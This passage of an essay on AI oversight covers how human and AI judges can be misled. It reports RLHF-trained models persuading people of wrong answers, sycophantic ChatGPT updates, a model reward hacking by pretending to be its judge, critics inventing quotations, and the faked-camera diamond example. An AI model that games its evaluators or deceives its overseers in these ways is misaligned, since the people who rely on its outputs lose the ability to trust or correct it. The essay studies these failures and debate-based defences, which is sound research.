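People sometimes accept an answer because it suddenly seems to make sense. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) tested whether this feeling could mislead people. They asked 300 participants to rate how true statements were, some of which contained a scrambled word that participants had to work out first. Participants gave higher ratings to statements whose scrambled word they had solved, even when the statements were false, and the effect was strongest when solving the word gave them an "aha" feeling. Solving an anagram is not evidence that a statement is true, so participants seem to have mistaken their satisfaction with the anagram for a sign that the statement was right.

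Feelings of insight are still some evidence that an answer is right. In other experiments with word puzzles, answers that came to people suddenly were right more often than answers they had worked out step by step. But the feeling is a poor guide when something other than the answer causes it, as a well-written explanation might. Osano similarly argues that an AI's step-by-step explanation in mathematics helps a student if it is right but makes a mistake more persuasive if it is wrong. Students seldom had this problem with calculators, which do only arithmetic and do it reliably.

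### Good ideas that reviewers turn down

A judge can also fail by rejecting good solutions, as the medieval observer would have done with the drawing of an air conditioner. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found signs of this among experts. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 150 medical research proposals, and measured each proposal's novelty by whether it combined topics that earlier papers had not. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

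The low scores weren't necessarily mistakes, since novel projects may fail more often than ordinary ones. To find out, researchers need to know what happened to rejected work. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most, including 12 that they never sent to reviewers.

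The journals' judgment had some value, because papers that reviewers rated more highly generally got more citations. Citations measure attention rather than correctness, and hindsight can make the rejection of a paper that became famous look more foolish than it was. But the editors clearly missed some papers that their colleagues found very useful.

When a plan could do harm, wrongly rejecting it is usually safer than wrongly accepting it. But a judge who marks down unfamiliar ideas will reject many of the ideas that made asking an AI system worthwhile.

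### Answers selected because people approve of them

The students who took the grammar test had no reason to think about who would mark their answers. But companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. When raters prefer an answer, training makes the model more likely to produce others like it, whether they preferred it because it was right or because it looked right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments of its answers. People had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. Although nobody had asked the model to mislead people, after the training it convinced them more often without being correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted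 rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

This makes a judge's approval less informative. Approval from the earlier judge, who accepted 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, tripled the odds that a proposal was good. If that judge's false acceptance rate rose by 18 points to 48%, approval would less than double the odds. The models in the experiment are now very old by the field's standards, and the judges had little time. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with current systems, but the judges' weaknesses are less likely to have changed.

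In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. It released an update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor more agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users who tried it seemed to like it and other measurements were good.

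Users may not see this kind of flattery as a fault. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. A model that took their side left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They still rated its answers higher in quality than those of a model that did not take their side.

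Christiano thinks that checking is usually much easier than finding. He accepts that someone who tried hard enough could make a computer chip that seemed useful but wasn't. But he thinks this would be much harder than making a useful chip, so someone who only wants people to *think* a chip is useful will normally make one that is. He expects the same of scientific theories and papers, if people evaluate them carefully. Even if someone did make a convincing fake, he thinks recognizing an argument that exposed it would be easier than designing it.

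His reply works best when bad work is hard to pass off as good. A buyer can run programs on a chip and time them, and the easiest way to pass that test is to build a fast chip. A person with a few minutes to judge an answer about a long passage has a much weaker test, and models learned to pass it more often without getting more answers right. Fraud is even harder to detect, because the deceiver can put all their effort into the places the judge is least likely to check.

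### Persuasive AI systems

An AI system can also affect the judge's decision by arguing for its answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with 19 language models. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

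People ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument, so being persuaded isn't always a failure of judgment. But a system may be almost as persuasive when it is wrong, and then a judge's approval would be very weak evidence that a proposal was good. Neither study compared how often people accepted right and wrong answers, because political opinions and donations mostly don't have right answers. The studies show that AI systems can change what people think and do, but not how often these systems could get an engineer to approve a faulty design.

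Persuasion matters less when the judge has a test that doesn't depend on the system's argument. A judge who multiplies 83 by 97 will get 8,051 even if the system argues persuasively for a different answer. Someone deciding whether a research proposal is promising has no such test, and may have to rely largely on how convincing it sounds.

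## Checking that a solution does no unwanted harm

A judge may have a reliable test of whether a solution works but no test of whether it is safe. A gardener who sprays a path with a new weedkiller can see within a week that the weeds are dead, but can't tell from the path whether the spray has reached the well. Contaminated water would be a *side effect*, a consequence outside the gardener's goal.

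One patch of dead weeds is enough to show that a weedkiller can work. To be harmless, it must do no damage in any garden where people use it, whatever the soil and weather. Even after a thousand dogs have been exposed to it and stayed healthy, a single poisoned dog would show that it is not harmless. Some goals are just as demanding, such as a hospital's need for a generator that starts in every power cut, but people usually want a solution to work in their own situation and to do no harm in any situation.

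### Why harmlessness is harder to confirm

Suppose an engineer designs a circuit to control a factory press. The circuit reads 100 on-off switches, one of which senses whether the safety guard is open, and it must never let the press close while the guard is open. The engineer can show that the press works by shutting the guard and pushing the start button. Showing by testing that the press is safe would require opening the guard and trying every setting of the other 99 switches. There are about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> settings, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need 20 trillion years. But if one setting is dangerous, anyone who knows which one can demonstrate it in a few seconds.

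Computer scientists put this kind of problem in a class called *co-NP*, which is like NP except that the certificates are for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. If the question is whether the press is safe at every setting, a dangerous setting is a certificate for "no". Nobody knows of any type of short certificate that confirms "yes" for every safe circuit. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

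A particular circuit may still be easy to prove safe. If the guard switch cuts the power to the press directly, the other 99 switches don't matter, and an inspector can see this from the wiring diagram.

Real plans are usually harder to check than the press, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. Harm may also depend on how other people respond to a plan. The judge then has to consider their possible responses, what the planner might do after each one, and so on.

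### What 3,000 harmless uses show

When people can't prove that something is safe, they can use it many times and count the accidents. Suppose that people use a new device 3,000 times and it harms nobody. If it did harm in 1 use out of every 1,000, the chance of such a good record would be:

(1 − 1/1,000)<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

If a solution caused harm in 1 of every 1,000 uses, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without harm. A higher rate would make that record even less likely, so after 3,000 harmless uses people can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, *n* harmless uses give an upper limit of about 3/*n*.

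This may not be very reassuring. If a million people used the device once a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 1,000 harmful uses a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, people would need to observe about 3 million uses without harm.

The calculation also applies only to circumstances like those in the trial. If all 3,000 uses took place in dry weather, they don't show whether the solution is safe in rain, and a short trial can't detect harms that appear decades later. The new version of Bun passed nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux alone, but users still found faults in situations that the tests didn't cover.

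A low failure rate is even less reassuring if someone is looking for an input that causes a failure. A program might mishandle one input in a trillion, so ordinary users would almost never encounter that input, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time.

### Finding a security hole and confirming one

Showing that a program has no security holes is very hard, because a defender has to protect the whole program while an attacker can concentrate on one weak place. Confirming a reported hole is usually much easier, because a developer can send the suspicious input to a test copy and see what happens. Some holes take longer to confirm, such as those that appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment.

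People who think that checking is generally easier than finding can reply that the judge can delegate the search for flaws, just as the judge delegated the search for a solution. An AI system could look through the settings of the factory press, and the engineer would only need to try the ones it reported as dangerous. The judge then only needs enough skill to recognize a flaw that someone has pointed out.

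AI critics do find real flaws that people miss. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist noted that an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that no human reviewer had mentioned. Another thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews made points that could only come from years of experience.

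### How debate narrows a disagreement

A critic's objection may itself be too complicated for the judge to assess. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

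Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large change to a computer program:

1. One system writes the change. The other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The critic picks a single step, which uses code from a shared library, and says that the library doesn't do what the author claims.
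4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the program will run with a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up the version number and decide who is right without understanding the whole change. Each reply has narrowed the disagreement, until it concerns a fact the judge can check.

The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and that the judge can tell at the end which side is right. Researchers have tested the second assumption with both people and AI systems.

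### Experiments with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured how accurately people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after AI help. A debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser that argued for one answer lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of comparisons with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before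 the debate to 57.6% afterward. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debates may have helped less than it suggests. Before seeing a debate, people were right less than half the time, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answer and guess again would have raised their accuracy to about half. The two groups ended 9 percentage points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, more than four in ten people chose the wrong answer.

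Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters. When people discussed the debate with each other, the discussion itself added nothing. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three quarters were right, but only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a judge who acted only on those would have to leave most questions undecided.

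Helping someone judge an AI system may be especially hard when the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who could see an AI system's answer and knew that such answers were usually but not always correct. Giving these people meaningful help proved difficult.

All three works concern factual questions or answers from an AI system. None tested whether debate helps people decide that a plan has no harmful side effects anywhere.

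### Experiments with AI judges

AI systems may do much of the judging, because people are too slow to assess every answer a model gives during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model wrote solutions to programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The experiment compared judges that saw only the strong model's defense of its answer with judges that also saw criticism from another copy of the strong model.

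The critic improved judgments in three of the five pairs of models. The judges' scores, which weighted accuracy on right and wrong answers equally, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in false acceptances. If a critic cut the earlier judge's false acceptance rate from 30% to 20%, approval would multiply the odds that a proposal was good by 4.5 instead of 3.

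In the best cases, the critic gave the judge something to check, such as an input for which the program produced the wrong output. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges in these pairs also did less checking of their own after a critic had spoken, and summarized its objection instead of testing it. In the pairs that did improve, a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

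Carro and colleagues got widely varying results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A model may follow an argument well enough to be persuaded by it without being able to tell which side is right.

These judges faced models that had not learned how to exploit their weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval instead of solving more problems. It began inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became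 more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to play both the solver and a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver stopped pretending to be the judge, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong. The model's best accuracy was slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without (72.6%). The model trained with the critic also largely kept its accuracy as training continued, while the one trained without it got worse. This matters for tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

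The critic needed restrictions too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, which easily misled the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's accuracy, although both sides still used capital letters and bold text to persuade it.

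A debate may itself have side effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that systems that debate honestly and follow the task's rules may still disclose unwanted information in the transcript.

### When nobody reports a flaw

A critic can show that a plan is harmful by pointing out a flaw, but if it finds none, the judge still can't be sure the plan is safe. Suppose that half of 100 proposed plans are harmful, and a critic catches 90% of those without ever raising a false alarm. It will catch 45 harmful plans and miss 5. Of the 55 plans that pass, 1 in 11 is still harmful, compared with half of the plans originally proposed.

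Researchers can measure the 90% in this example by putting known flaws into plans and counting how many the critic finds. But the critic may do worse with flaws that the researchers could not have invented, which are the ones the judge most needs help finding. The critic might also know about a flaw and not report it, especially if the training that made the solver dishonest also made the critic dishonest.

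Those who think people can delegate the search for flaws sometimes ask for an example of a real security hole that remained hard to confirm after someone pointed it out. A lack of examples would be only weak evidence that such holes are rare, because people would probably dismiss a report they couldn't confirm as a false alarm, and a hole that nobody found would leave no record.

### Arguments that hide their mistakes

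Even if both debaters know that an argument is wrong, they may be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below a certain point and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could keep dividing the range until only a factor remained, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number.

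Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little. In the physics debates, however, they saw no easy way to tell the honest arguments from the dishonest ones. Even in a dishonest argument, almost any step the judge examined would be correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

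The judge can't ask for every step, either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system might reach a conclusion by a fairly short calculation in its own terms, while a version that people could follow would be far too long even for the system to write out. Debate is supposed to avoid this problem by having the judge examine only a small part of the argument, but that works only if somebody knows which part to examine.

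A claim that a plan is harmless can easily combine many smaller claims. Someone who says the plan is safe in each of 1,000 situations is making 1,000 claims, and the whole claim is false if any one of them is false.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. One system, the *prover*, defends a claim, and the other, the *estimator*, says how likely its parts are to be true:

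1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of them and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and it earns more for larger errors. Suppose that one of 100 smaller claims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can assign each claim a 99% probability of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimator will be off by only one percentage point and the prover will gain very little. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a mistake that it can't find itself.

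The same rule can make an honest prover lose. If all 100 claims are true but the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still insist that one is false and give each a probability of 99%. The prover can again show an error of only one point. To win, an honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small part of the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement *stability*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, an argument has stability *ρ* when:

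probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For the conclusion that needs all 100 claims, *ρ* is 100. If an argument concludes that most studies of a drug support its use, and two thirds of them do, then one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to overturn the majority. If the faulty studies are a random quarter of the supporting ones, *ε* is 1/4 and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

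Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false claims, but the judge will have to reject some true ones. The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover can correctly tell whether each smaller claim it uses is true, that both systems have learned to play the game well, and that people judge the final claims correctly. It holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular plan can still be wrong.

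The first version of the proof of the guarantee defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the original.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limitations. In its version of debate, the critic can either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose one of its smaller claims to examine. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact most don't. A critic who picks at random one of the papers said to support it has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't. If the claim about that paper breaks down in the same way, and so does the next claim chosen, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate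 300 times would expose the lie with about 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean judging nearly a million claims. This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does.

But if the prover says only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single faulty paper would reverse the result, and the critic would have to check all 50. The new rules reject such an argument. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules could do fundamentally better if the debaters can only ask for human judgments and know nothing about how people arrive at them.

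This is a serious limitation for judging harm, because an argument that a program has no security holes usually depends on every part being secure, much as a mathematical proof depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Designers can also add independent safeguards, so that harm requires several of them to fail at once.

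### Accepting only checkable solutions

Another possibility is to accept only solutions in a form that is easy to check. For example, some websites refuse raw HTML but accept Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, and convert it to HTML themselves. Barnes and Christiano similarly suggest looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find any flaws.

The factory could accept only presses whose guard switch cuts the power directly. An inspector would then check one connection instead of 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> settings. Similarly, a company that asks an AI system for software could require the program to run without access to the internet or customers' files. Its reviewers would still have to check that the barrier that blocks this access works, but they could check it once and use it for many programs.

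A restriction of this kind doesn't have to rule out surprising ideas. Lean could check the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture despite its strange construction. But a journal that required Lean proofs would have rejected more than half of the main results in OpenAI's release, including some that may well be correct.

The form also protects people only from the harms it excludes. A Markdown post can still contain a lie or a link to a fraudulent shop. Rust's strict compiler accepted the translation of Bun even though it contained new faults.

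The rule for the press would also exclude some safe designs. An AI system might propose a press with no guard, which tracks the operator's hands with cameras and stops before it can touch them. This press might be faster and prevent more injuries than the old design, but the inspector would have to reject it because it has no guard switch to check.

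## Results that cannot be judged even in hindsight

Suppose the factory installs the camera-guarded press after all, and nobody gets hurt in the first year. That doesn't prove the choice was right, though the manager may feel it does, because the old press might not have hurt anyone that year either, or the new one may be straining workers' wrists without anyone realizing the press is the cause. People usually learn more about a solution by using it than by looking at it, but they may still be unable to tell whether it was good.

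### An air conditioner with one hose

In April 2022 Wentworth searched Amazon for the best-rated new air conditioner. The one he describes in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. It was a portable machine with a single hose running to the window. This type of machine takes in air from the room and moves heat from one part of that air to the other, then blows the cool part back into the room and the hot part out of the window. Warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps around the house to replace the air blown out. A second hose would avoid this by letting the machine use outdoor air to carry the heat away.

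Wentworth argued that buyers feel the cool air in front of an air conditioner and don't blame it for the warm air coming in elsewhere. None of the reviews he saw, including one-star reviews, mentioned the problem. He concluded that a fault nobody notices can last as long as the product stays on sale, and he expected the same of AI systems.

Christiano thought the air conditioner was a poor example. He estimated that having one hose made such machines about 25–30% less efficient, which many buyers might accept for the convenience. His estimate used a simple formula:

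share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature)

The top line is the heat that each unit of incoming air brings into the house, and the bottom line is the heat that each unit of exhaust takes out. If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine loses 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling.

He also cited official efficiency ratings and tests by the review site Wirecutter, which had found little difference between the two designs. But Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, and the official rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so leaks hardly affected the result. Christiano agreed that the rating was too generous, but thought correcting it gave roughly his original figure.

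### Testing a second hose

Wentworth planned to add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his one-hose air conditioner. He published the predictions beforehand in *Preregistration*. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures by at least 50%, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

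Both were wrong. With the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, an increase of 10%, according to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. With the fan on high, the difference rose from 18.7°F with one hose to 22.2°F with two, or 19%.

Then Wentworth switched the machine off and found that the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighboring rooms kept it cool. The machine therefore accounted for only a small part of the difference he had measured. Compared with leaving it off, running the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, which was the factor of two he had guessed. He had not planned this analysis, and he told readers to be suspicious of it.

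How much the second hose improved the cooling depends heavily on how warm the room would have been without the air conditioner. Wentworth measured that in the evening, when the room was 13.1°F cooler than the 82°F outdoors, or about 69°F. One commenter subtracted the same 13.1 degrees from the warmer daytime temperature and got about 73°F. If that was right, one hose had cooled the room by about 7°F and two hoses by nearly 10°F, an improvement of about 35%, which is within the range Christiano predicted. On either calculation, the second hose made the room about 2.5°F cooler. Nobody measured the room at the same time of day with the air conditioner off, so it remains uncertain whether that is a large improvement.

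Wentworth still thought the one-hose design was a mistake. A hose costs about $20 and the machine $300–500, so he thought a second hose would clearly be worth buying unless it improved performance by much less than 30%. A commenter who had designed consumer products replied that the price of the hose is only part of the cost. Adding a hose to a one-hose machine would also put it in competition with machines designed for two, which are already on sale and would work better. A Dutch reader found that only 3 of the 694 models at a large online store had two hoses, and suggested that people in the Netherlands need an air conditioner for only a few days a year and that even a weak one is enough.

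Another commenter, who had worked on energy regulations, thought buyers really were making a mistake. If a second hose added 15% to the price and 25% to the cooling, they could get the same cooling for less money from a smaller two-hose machine. Christiano found two errors of his own that roughly canceled out. After allowing for humidity, he raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%.

After two months of argument and an experiment, people who understood the physics still disagreed about whether a common household machine was badly designed. The buyers who gave it five stars had much less information. But Wentworth chose the example because it seemed to support his view, and he acknowledged that even if he was right about it, it would be weak evidence about other products.

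### When nobody can tell which part failed

People may see that something has failed and still not know whose work was at fault. Wentworth illustrates this with a pirate crew that keeps its gold in one chest, with a section for each pirate. A storm mixes up the coins. Each pirate knows how much he had but doesn't trust the others to be honest, so the captain has them all write down their amounts in secret. If the total matches the gold in the chest, each pirate gets what he claimed. If it doesn't, the captain throws the chest into the sea.

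If everyone else is honest, a pirate who claims one extra coin loses all his gold, so the rule gives him a good reason to tell the truth. But it doesn't reveal who lied when the total is wrong, and a single honest mistake in counting costs the whole crew its gold.

In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth describes a similar problem in an expensive project that a company can attempt only once. Each of 100 workers makes one part, and the product works only if every part does. If each part is 99% reliable and the faults are independent, the chance that the whole product works is:

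0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

Suppose the product fails. Before the launch, there was a 1% chance that any particular part was faulty. Now the chance is 0.01/0.63, or about 1.6%. The failure has told the company almost nothing about any one worker. A success would have been much more informative, because it would have shown that all 100 parts worked. (This would not be true of a backup part that the product never had to use.)

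The company would also struggle to identify a careless worker from repeated launches. If one part were only 90% reliable, the product would succeed about 33% of the time instead of 37%, and the company would need thousands of launches to be confident of the difference. It could copy the captain and punish everyone after each failure. But the product would fail 63% of the time even if everyone took care, so the workers would demand higher pay to accept the risk. They would also have less reason to be careful if they expected the product to fail anyway. Testing each part before assembly would work better, as long as the parts behave the same way once put together.

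### The alternative that nobody tried

To know how much good a solution did, people need to compare two results:

effect of the solution = result with it − result without it

People can observe what happens with an AI's solution or without it, but not both for the same case at the same time, just as the owner of a repaired car can't find out how it would have run with the old parts.

Results are especially hard to judge when a solution is supposed to prevent something. In the 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. When the new year came, there were few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been great. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few problems. But those countries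 used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had repaired, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs.

Researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest, but a government that follows an AI system's advice on a peace treaty has only one war to end, so it has no comparison group.

### Harm that appears years later

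From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic estrogen that they believed prevented miscarriages. A woman who took it and had a healthy baby might credit the drug. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago reported that DES did not prevent miscarriages, based on a trial of about 1,600 women, roughly half of whom had received a placebo. Many doctors continued to prescribe it. They had little reason to think it was dangerous, since the babies seemed well.

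In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues reported on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of the women's mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer had. Later that year, the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women, which they had been doing for about three decades.

The women who took the drug could not have discovered this harm by watching their own health or their babies'. It appeared in about 1 in 1,000 of their daughters, often when the daughters were in their teens or twenties. Doctors noticed it because this cancer was almost unknown in women so young. If DES had caused one extra case per 1,000 of a common disease, eight patients would not have stood out, and people might still think the drug was useless but harmless.

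### A picture of the diamond

Delayed harm at least becomes visible eventually. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines cases in which the evidence itself is misleading. In its main example, an AI system controls a complicated vault that protects a diamond. Its plans are too intricate for people to follow, so they judge each plan by whether a camera will show the diamond still in place at the end.

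A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People who judged by the video would give full marks to a plan that allowed this, and watching the real footage afterward would not correct their mistake. With extra cameras, they would catch a simple trick, but a more elaborate plan could still fool them.

The AI system may have the information that people lack. To predict what the camera will show, it may have to work out that the thief will put a picture there. People could therefore try to train a second program, a *reporter*, to answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the system's internal calculations. They would train it on cases where they knew the answer.

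Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One would report what the system had worked out about the diamond, and the other would predict what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers would differ only when the video fooled people, and in those cases people have no correct answers to use for training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several training methods meant to produce the first reporter, and describe how each might produce the second instead.

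Someone could open the door of a real vault and look inside. The problem is serious when people cannot check independently because all their evidence comes through instruments that the system can affect.

### Disagreement about what counts as success

People who agree on all the facts about a result may still disagree about whether it was good. The one-hose air conditioner cools the room it stands in but makes the rest of the house warmer. Christiano thought buyers mostly care about the room they are in. A commenter who had shared houses in mind proposed calling such machines "type D", for defecting against one's housemates. More temperature measurements wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose comfort matters.

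The same person may also give different answers at different times. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with an AI system that seemed likely to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Among conversations that users rated, these received a thumbs up more often than conversations in general. Users gave the ratings before most of the consequences could have appeared, and the researchers had identified potential rather than actual harm. Some of these users may later have regretted following the advice, while others may still have been glad of it. A company that wants to train its model on user approval therefore has to decide when to ask for it.

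### Why "I would have recognized it" is weak evidence

When people do know how something turned out, they tend to exaggerate how obvious it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had not been told an ending gave the British about a one-in-three chance of winning, while those told that the British had won gave them, on average, over one in two. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but they still rated the reported ending as more likely than did people who had not been told it.

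This is called *hindsight bias*, and it also affects people's memories of their own opinions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later, if the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

People also judge a decision by its result even when the person who made it could not have known how it would turn out, a tendency called *outcome bias*. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. Results can be good evidence about a decision when they reveal something about what the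 decision-maker knew, but these participants had already read what the surgeon knew.

People who say they would have recognized a good solution may be wrong, because they usually learn of the solution and its success together. For example, anyone who reads about AlphaGo's move 37 today already knows that it is famous, so they can't find out whether they would have thought it was a mistake.

Christiano's reaction to the air conditioner debate shows how hard such claims are to test. He had assumed that every unit of air the machine blew out would cause an extra unit of warm air to leak in. A commenter pointed out that some air leaks into a house anyway, so the extra leakage is smaller. Christiano first wondered how the normal rate of leakage could matter, then accepted the point and wrote that he would probably have noticed it himself after a few hours' thought. He may be right, but he can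 no longer try the problem without knowing the answer.

A better test would show judges a mixture of good and bad proposals without the results, record their verdicts, and only then reveal what happened. Publishing predictions in advance does something similar for forecasts. Because everyone could read Wentworth's main prediction, he had to admit that it was wrong. Publishing it didn't stop him from choosing a poor measurement, and he thought the lesson was that people's first choice of measurement usually fails to capture what they meant it to.

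### Asking for a rating after simulated results

Two training methods published in January 2025 address these problems in opposite ways. One is designed to give judges hindsight before they rate an AI system's answer. In ordinary RLHF, people usually rate an answer soon after receiving it, when they can only guess how the advice will work out, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic.

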